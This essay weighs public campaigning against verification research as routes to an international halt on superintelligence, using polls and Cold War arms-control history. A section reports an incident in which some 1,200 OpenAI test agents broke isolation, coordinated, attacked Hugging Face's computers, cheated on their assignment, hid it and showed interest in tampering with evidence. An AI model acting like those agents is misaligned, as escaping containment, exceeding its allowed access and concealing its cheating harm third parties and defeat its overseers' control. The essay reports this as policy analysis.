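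Concern about jobs is a more obvious explanation. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), Quinnipiac found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce employment. Gallup found that attitudes to AI had cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Many of them may never have heard MIRI's argument.

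AI companies and their employees have also spread the warning. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reported in July that an Anthropic advertisement implied AI could kill everyone. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Voters who became frightened that week may have been reacting to people in the industry rather than to campaigners for a halt.

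It is easier to credit campaigns for what politicians did. ControlAI briefed many of the British lawmakers who later supported it, helped Sobel draft an earlier amendment in March 2026 and published the September letter. It is hard to imagine the letter getting so many signatures without that work, though the summer's news probably made people more willing to sign.

Sanders's case is more mixed. His concern clearly came before the summer's events. In March 2026 he proposed a national moratorium on data centres, partly to protect "the future of humanity", according to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. At his April forum he quoted a long list of expert warnings, which groups like MIRI had spent years publicising. He called for an outright ban only in September, and gave a particular incident as one of his reasons.

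### The Hugging Face incident as a warning shot

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and the internet set up a shared message board. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, and ran their own code on its computers. According to Axios, they were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. *Do not accept* recounts that investigators found one in five had shown an interest in tampering with evidence. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

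Many people expect governments to act on AI only after a warning shot. In August, MIRI's governance team published a framework for judging whether an event is likely to work as one. The event must happen early enough for governments to respond. It must be sudden, make a strong impression, and surprise people enough that they reconsider their beliefs. People must blame AI for it and want to restrain AI rather than build more. Finally, somebody must have a suitable policy ready.

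The team applied this framework to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It listed AI systems that escape human control as a subject for later work. The assessments of the Hugging Face incident below therefore apply the team's criteria to a case the team did not grade.

| Condition | How well the incident meets it |
|---|---|
| It happens | Fully |
| There is time to respond | Probably, though some forecasters expect AI to match AI researchers during 2027 |
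| It makes a strong impression | Partly: the agents' messages were eerie, but the attack did not disrupt most people's lives |
| It is sudden | Partly: OpenAI disclosed it at the end of July, and the full seriousness became clear only in late August |
| It surprises people | Probably, for those who thought of AI as a chatbot |
| People blame AI | Yes, because the agents carried out the attack themselves |
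| People want to restrain AI | To some extent: Sanders used it to argue for a ban, but the US government chose voluntary commitments |
| A policy is ready | Partly: bills and a draft treaty existed, but much of the verification technology did not |

The Hugging Face incident's weakest point is probably the impression it made. MIRI's team compares the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline with attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The pipeline attack caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, and drew in the White House. The attacks on Ukraine's grid were technically more sophisticated but cut the electricity for only a few hours, and people outside the security profession soon forgot them. Visible disruption seems to matter more than technical sophistication. On that measure, the Hugging Face incident was closer to the attacks on Ukraine's grid.

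AI was easier to blame in the Hugging Face case. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never establish what part AI had played. At Hugging Face, AI's role was clear, and a senator could quote the agents' own messages as evidence. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective".

MIRI's team concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that campaigners should not wait for one. The team worries that people will get used to incidents as they get worse, and that governments will respond to AI cyberattacks by buying more AI for defence. The Hugging Face incident fits this view fairly well. Within two months it had helped produce a bill and featured in a good deal of campaigning, but companies continued to release more powerful models.

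Some people who favour a pause would spend their effort differently. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence may arrive in early 2028 and that a pause might have to begin within 6 to 12 months. He recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurs in the next six months. Otherwise, he would pressure AI companies and the California state government. If he is right about the timing, a national campaign that needs several years to change public opinion will finish too late.

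Others doubt that politicians will act only after a disaster. One argument is that most past regulation dealt with dangers that threatened the public but not the politicians themselves, who could wait for an outcry. Superintelligence would threaten them and their families too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had seen one explode, so leaders who believed the warnings might act similarly. A reader objected that most people form beliefs about such things through emotion and rarely through abstract prediction. He suggested that realistic stories or films might have some of the effect of a real disaster.

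Campaigns and incidents probably work better together. An incident attracts attention that no campaign could attract, and campaigners can explain what it means and offer a response. MIRI's team thinks AI governance groups can make a large difference by having that response ready. If so, a poll taken between incidents could underestimate the value of earlier persuasion, because much of the benefit would appear only after the next incident.

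### The argument over the November advertisement

The "Do not accept" film is MIRI's most direct attempt to reach people who have never read about AI risk, and critics on the forum LessWrong doubted it would work on them. One critic, rcc, had complained that the campaign never explained superintelligence, and thought viewers might confuse superintelligence with the administration's new name for all AI. The film also asserted that superintelligence threatens everything people love without explaining why.

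rcc had no objection to emotional advertising. The complaint was that the film made viewers feel bad about human extinction, which almost everyone already opposes, and then asked them to oppose superintelligence. Unless the viewer sees how one leads to the other, the emotion gives her no reason to act. She has to visit the website to find the argument, and rcc doubted that a sceptical person would bother.

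One reader, Caleb Biddulph, replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from films like *The Terminator*. He thought the movement had plenty of intellectual arguments but too few emotional ones, and that many people respond better if the emotion comes first and the explanation later. rcc answered that most people know AI through bad customer-service chatbots and find the connection with *The Terminator* far-fetched.

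Another reader, Seth Herd, thought almost any advertising was better than none. He argued that if an issue never appears in advertisements, people may conclude that hardly anybody cares about it. The Hugging Face incident had also been in the news, so some viewers would already know of an example of AI disobeying instructions.

Herd and rcc were partly judging the film by different standards. A film can remind worried people that others share their concern even if it converts no one. If MIRI wants the campaign to create new supporters, rcc's objection is serious, and MIRI could test it cheaply by asking cinema audiences afterwards what superintelligence is and why it might be dangerous. The website answers part of the criticism, though not for people who see only a poster. The first claim visitors see there is that AI systems are already escaping control, with the Hugging Face attack as evidence.

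### Could the campaigns provoke opposition?

Some of the people most hostile to AI companies regard extinction warnings as a distraction. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. When Wennerberg asked why opponents of data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from ordinary harms.

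An AI company's advertisement that hints at extinction makes this suspicion easier to believe, so Anthropic's warnings may both spread the pessimists' message and discredit it. Wennerberg, who thinks the researchers are sincere, also blames the way they talk. Some mention human extinction as casually as trivia, and others add so many qualifications that it is easy to miss.

Even sympathetic readers can react badly. Ronacher, a programmer, agreed with Amodei's observations and most of his concerns, but felt strongly opposed to his essay on pacing AI. Ronacher worries mainly about what AI will do to people outside the companies that control it. Someone with that worry might see an agreement among the leading companies as a way to protect their own position.

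Blunt language may also have drawbacks. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the name of MIRI's book, concedes that public campaigns tend towards sensationalism, but points out that people also strongly tend to assume everything will be fine. It accepts that the book and its title may prove a mistake if the optimists are right about some things. MIRI would have trouble recovering its credibility if several years passed without anything resembling the danger it had described.

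Party politics could also harden opinion. Voters who dislike Sanders, a left-wing senator, may come to dislike a ban because he supports it. So far there is little sign of this. The Data for Progress poll found a gap of only nine points between Democrats and Republicans, and Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres. Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Democrats. Senator John Fetterman called the March moratorium "China First", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*.

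Fetterman's objection is probably the most likely to grow. A ban with no chance of passing costs the AI industry nothing, and voters can support it without thinking about China. If a halt became a real possibility, companies would spend more to defeat it, and opponents would ask how anyone could be sure that China had stopped too.

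## Does progress on verification create political will, or must will come first?

Politicians who reject a halt because China might cheat could change their minds if engineers found a reliable way to catch cheating. Verification research would then create some political will. Political will could also advance verification, since governments that badly wanted a halt could pay for the research and admit inspectors they would refuse today. The formula *P* = *W* × *V* multiplies the chance of enough political will by the chance that verification is ready. Anyone using it will miss both effects if they assume that work on one never changes the other.

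Even small effects of this kind would matter. With *W* at 0.05 and *V* at 0.60, $1M of research that raises *V* to 0.66 adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a halt. If the research also persuades a few officials and raises *W* to 0.0525, the gain is 0.465 points, which is 55% larger. A campaign produces the same gain if it raises *W* to 0.055 and the newly interested governments then raise *V* to 0.63. A funder choosing between research and campaigning therefore needs to know whether verification progress is more likely to create political will or the reverse.

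### Verification first

A halt that nobody can check is open to an obvious objection, so many ministers will avoid the subject. On this view, verification research gives cautious officials more agreements they can suggest without looking naive.

Tools for slowing AI also attract people who would not ask for a halt. In July, AI company employees asked the US government for a way to pace automated research. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that the tools have to exist before people need them.

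During the Cold War, better monitoring seems to have made an arms control deal possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares two similar attempts to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Talks about freezing these weapons failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which had become good enough for each side to count the other's missile silos.

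Other things besides verification changed between 1964 and 1972. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority, but by 1972 it had caught up. The superpowers had also built the satellites used for verification to spy on each other, and would have built them without any prospect of a treaty. AI companies and governments have some reasons to improve the security of data centres even without a treaty, but much less reason to develop equipment that lets a rival check what happens inside.

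### Will first

People who think political will must come first can point to how much inspectors achieve when a government has to let them in. After the First World War, the Allies supervised German disarmament on site without satellites or electronic sensors, and even checked that civilian aviation was not hiding an air force. Coe and Vaynman report that France, which was inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked, although Germany secretly trained military pilots at a base in the Soviet Union. Germany had accepted the inspectors only because it had lost a war, whereas an AI halt would need two undefeated powers to accept them willingly.

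Without political will, better verification technology may have no use. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that two nuclear rivals must be seriously open to a deal before it is worth asking how to make a particular agreement enforceable, and that this openness seemed to be missing. A government that does not want a deal can also use verification as an excuse, by demanding more certainty than any inspector could provide.

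Political will matters again once inspectors have found a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront rivals who break agreements because officials want to protect the negotiating process (NIPP, 2026). If nobody reacts to violations, a cheat loses nothing by getting caught, so raising the chance of detection from 20% to 95% does not deter anyone.

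The view that political will must come first is less convincing when it assumes that willing governments can always get the verification they need. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that some obstacles would remain even if governments were serious. Research on algorithms, for example, would still be much harder to monitor than chips, which could limit how long an agreement lasted.

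Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. An international body that approves new systems might have to share algorithms and other secrets among its members. Governments could agree to stop first and decide later how to approve new systems, but if much development continued despite the halt, they might have to decide soon. Two governments could therefore sincerely want restraint and still lack a workable way to manage it.

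### When the opening is shorter than the wait

Political will may also arrive suddenly and then fade. Carlsmith thinks it could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and he favours "building the brakes" in advance, so that people can stop if they get stronger evidence of danger. MIRI makes a similar case for its off switch. In a later book on arms control, described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreements between enemies possible. Nobody can schedule such events, so researchers have to begin projects that take years without knowing when governments will want the results.

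Suppose a monitoring system takes three years to develop and install, and governments' willingness to agree to a halt lasts only one year. Engineers who start when that year begins will finish two years after it ends. To finish before it ends, they must start more than two years before it begins.

Nobody knows when a political opening will begin. To show the effect of waiting, the table assumes that one is equally likely to begin at any time in the next five years. Unless a row states otherwise, the opening lasts one year and the equipment takes three years to get ready.

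| Plan | Chance that the equipment is ready before the opening closes |
|---|---|
| Start today | 60% |
| Start in one year | 40% |
| Start when the opening begins | 0% |
| Start today and cut the work to two years | 80% |
| Start today, while campaigners keep the opening going for two years | 80% |
| Start when the opening begins, with equipment that takes nine months | 100%, with three months to spare |

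Shortening the work by a year helps as much as keeping politicians interested for another year, so engineers and campaigners can partly make up for each other's delays. The figures are optimistic because they leave out the time governments need to negotiate. If governments needed six months for this after the equipment was finished, the figure in the first row would fall from 60% to 50%.

The assumption of a single missed chance may also be too strict. Governments could use a brief opening to begin a crude halt with intrusive inspections, and install less intrusive equipment later. Starting work on that equipment early then matters most if governments are willing to stop but unwilling to admit inspectors. But equipment designed today might not suit the AI systems or training methods of 2029.

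Persuasion also takes time to prepare. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) thinks the window for slowing AI is probably short, and says that organising people, moving money and turning it into results all take time. Gates, who founded a grassroots group, wants donors to act within weeks. A campaign that starts recruiting volunteers after an alarming incident may be as late as an engineer who starts designing sensors then.

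### Public alarm and the nuclear test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of them died that September. Over the next few years, people in many countries came to fear fallout from nuclear tests. By early 1958 more than 9,000 scientists had signed a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling for a ban on testing. So there was a good deal of public pressure for a ban before the nuclear powers had agreed on any way to verify one.

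Technical work then helped start the negotiations. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of about 170 ground stations and ten ships could detect most explosions above five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious signals. The day after the meeting ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and suspend American tests for a year. Talks opened that October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing for almost three years.

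More research made a full nuclear test ban harder to reach. New American measurements suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. A physicist at RAND also calculated that a country could hide a test by setting off the explosion inside a huge underground cavity, which would muffle it. Funders who hope verification research will create political will can expect some results like these, because researchers also discover problems with detection and new ways to cheat.

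The negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans had once wanted about 20 and by early 1963 were asking for seven, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. He saw inspections as an opportunity for espionage. The two governments also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

To see how much the difference between three and seven inspections might have mattered, suppose the Soviet Union produced 100 suspicious signals in a year and five came from secret tests. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 14% chance of visiting at least one test site if they made three visits, and a 31% chance if they made seven. Both figures would be higher in practice, because inspectors would pick the most suspicious signals. Seven visits are clearly better, but leaders who badly wanted a full ban could probably have settled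 on five visits. President Kennedy also needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators distrusted Soviet promises.

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union set aside a full ban on nuclear tests, and within two weeks they had agreed on a partial one. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect explosions without entering another's territory. Underground tests remained legal. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had given Kennedy and Khrushchev more reason to reach an agreement, and limits on verification strongly influenced which tests it banned.

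The partial ban removed most of the fallout, and much of the public pressure disappeared with it. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. By the time a full ban opened for signature in 1996, seismologists had far better equipment and the ban's supporters had designed a worldwide monitoring system. The US Senate still rejected the full ban in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

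The public in this history mainly wanted to stop the harm it could see, which is worrying for AI campaigners. If voters are angry about AI mostly because of jobs, electricity bills or cyberattacks, governments might satisfy them with an agreement that deals with those problems and does nothing about the race to superintelligence.

### When enough inspection is too much

Khrushchev's worry about spies is an example of the problem that Coe and Vaynman think has done most to prevent arms control. States could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm, and in principle they could prove they were complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. They usually refuse such inspections because inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy in a war or an arms race.

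Coe and Vaynman describe this with a model in which one state might arm secretly while the other watches. If the second state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with the outcome if the deal collapses, and *k* is the cost of trying. In each period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. The discount factor δ < 1 reflects how much states care about the future. The left side is what a would-be cheat expects to lose, and the right side what it expects to gain.

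Better monitoring raises τ, which makes a deal more likely. Raising *S* or lowering *G* also makes a deal more likely, and persuasion could do both, for instance by convincing a government that superintelligence would kill its own people.

If intelligence alone is not enough, the watched state can raise τ further by letting in inspectors, but it will do so only up to the point where the other state would be tempted to exploit what it learned. Suppose one government needs a 40% chance of detecting a secret programme each year, and its rival will allow only enough access for a 30% chance. They cannot make a deal even if both want one. A sensor that gave a 45% chance with the same access would make a deal possible, and so would a new leader of the rival state who worried less about spies and allowed more access.

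Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but could not agree to limit armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch from civilian to military production, and a government would have had to let foreign inspectors inside for them to check it properly. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. Large data centres resemble battleships, since outsiders can find them without permission. The chips inside are more like aircraft factories, because they can do permitted or forbidden work.

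A state that refuses to admit inspectors is also not necessarily cheating. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared for his life because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. China might likewise refuse to open military data centres because it fears spying, intends to cheat, or both.

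Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is such an obstacle because each side refuses the inspections that would reassure the other side's hawks. They have a point, but the two explanations are hard to separate. A leader who wants an agreement may be more willing to decide that inspections are safe, and the negotiating records will then show a change of opinion about inspections, even if the desire for an agreement caused it.

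Their model also assumes that arming is wasteful, whereas AI has large commercial benefits. They mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, a deal the model does not cover. Spies could have checked such a ban, but nobody would have accepted the economic loss. MIRI's rule that owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't confirm is a milder version of the same bargain.

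A neutral inspector could avoid some of these problems by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out spies, which is difficult after what happened in Iraq.

### The freeze movement and the 1987 missile treaty

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and polls found that around seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, close to the 68% support in the recent Data for Progress poll on AI. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze later that year. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. The two countries never adopted it.

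The Americans and Soviets did eventually sign a narrower treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after one round of failed negotiations. These missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not count them. Between 1980 and 1983 the Americans proposed inspections at almost any missile facility, at any time. The Soviets objected that inspectors would study their other weapons. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets.

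The second round, from 1985 to 1987, went better for two reasons. The Americans proposed close inspection of only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in the Soviet Union, and according to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership there decided that the armed forces were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The resulting treaty eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles.

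Political will came before most of the detailed design of verification. The Americans worked out the narrower scheme after the talks had resumed, when they had a serious prospect of an agreement. The governments did not wait for all the equipment either, and the inspectors at the Soviet factory began using their X-ray machine only in 1990, nearly two years after the treaty took effect. Verification still mattered, since arguments about inspections continued after the negotiators had settled most other terms.

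The freeze movement's contribution is harder to judge. Some historians think the movement pushed Reagan towards negotiation, while others give more credit to Gorbachev or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. At best, the campaigners helped bring about something different from what they had asked for, and it took seven years, a delay that could be far too long for AI.

### If only a year is left

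Jurkovic fears that a pause may have to begin within 6 to 12 months, so he challenges slow work on both verification and persuasion. He expects AI to automate much of AI research during 2027, largely because of findings by the evaluation group METR about research at Anthropic. He argues that most people doing non-technical work on AI safety are following plans that will produce results too late, so he favours pressing AI companies and California first.

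He also proposes work for technical people, though he does not ask them to perfect the equipment a treaty would need. Outside experts would prepare for a pause by measuring how fast AI is improving, how much of the research AI itself does, and how companies divide their computing power. Others would work inside companies to investigate incidents and signs of misalignment. Company employees could help by giving these outsiders access and time. He wants some researchers to continue working on alignment in case no pause comes.

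Measurements of this kind are easier to arrange than inspections of a rival state, because a company can volunteer its records or a legislature can demand them. They could support a limit on the share of a company's computing power used for AI research, but they would not show whether China was obeying the same limit.

The table compares Jurkovic's forecast with later dates, using past examples and published estimates. The judgements assume that work starts in December 2026 and has to produce results before superintelligence arrives.

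| Work | Time it might take | Superintelligence in early 2028 | End of 2029 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency law in California | 6 to 12 months | In time | In time | In time |
| Outside measurement of AI research at companies | Months, if companies cooperate | In time | In time | In time |
| Monitoring equipment that protects secrets | About 3 years | Too late | Just too late or barely in time | In time |
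| New security features installed in most AI chips | 3 to 9 years | Too late | Probably too late | Probably in time |
| A mass movement that ends in a treaty | About 7 years, as with the freeze movement | Too late | Too late | In time |

Quick options, such as companies slowing down voluntarily, have problems too. Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models even if competitors carry on, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The paper also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks it would be a terrible plan to give up on laws and treaties and rely on companies to slow themselves down.

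Hashim, who wrote their main article, thinks Congress might still act but that the states are more likely to. In November a report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state the power to cap AI systems' self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

Even state legislation may be slow. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that new Californian laws usually take effect the following January. To act within 6 to 12 months, the state would have to pass an urgent bill by a two-thirds vote or use the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. Moses cites Jurkovic's estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, so a few more might make a noticeable difference.

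In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

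Lifland puts American political will first and international verification second. If the American lead is only about six months, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, governments would have to rely on the inspection methods they already have.

### The danger of planning for one date

Forecasts like Jurkovic's change quickly. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, written in December 2024, he expected artificial general intelligence around the end of 2027. By February 2026 he had moved his median forecast to the end of 2029, and in November he moved it back to around the end of 2027. A three-year verification project would have looked worthwhile in February and hopeless in November, but one started in February would have been a quarter finished by then.

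In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives somewhat less than even odds that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027, and would be surprised if nothing close to that happened by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks a plan that assumes more time than this is bad, but so is one with no fallback if the crucial events come later.

An example with invented numbers shows how confident a group would have to be in a near date for superintelligence before it ignored the later ones. Suppose the group has $2M. If superintelligence is about a year away, slow work does not help, but the first $1M spent on quick work raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point and the second by half a point. If superintelligence is further off, quick work does not help, but the first $1M spent on slow work raises the chance by one point. Splitting the money equally gains one point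 either way. Spending it all on quick work gains 1.5 points if the date is near and nothing if it is not, so this is better than splitting the money only if the group puts the chance of the near date above two thirds.

Hurry can also do harm. Carlsmith worries that badly designed restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Shengjia Zhao, one of the employees quoted in *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that a poor international scheme could make things worse. A group that expects only one chance may accept these risks, but they are much harder to justify if it turns out to have several more years to act.

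Slow verification work could be useful even if Jurkovic is right about the date. If companies or governments began a crude pause in late 2027, superintelligence would not arrive on schedule in early 2028. Equipment that engineers began developing in December 2026 could be ready at the end of 2029, when governments might be tired of hosting foreign inspectors and looking for a reason to end the pause.
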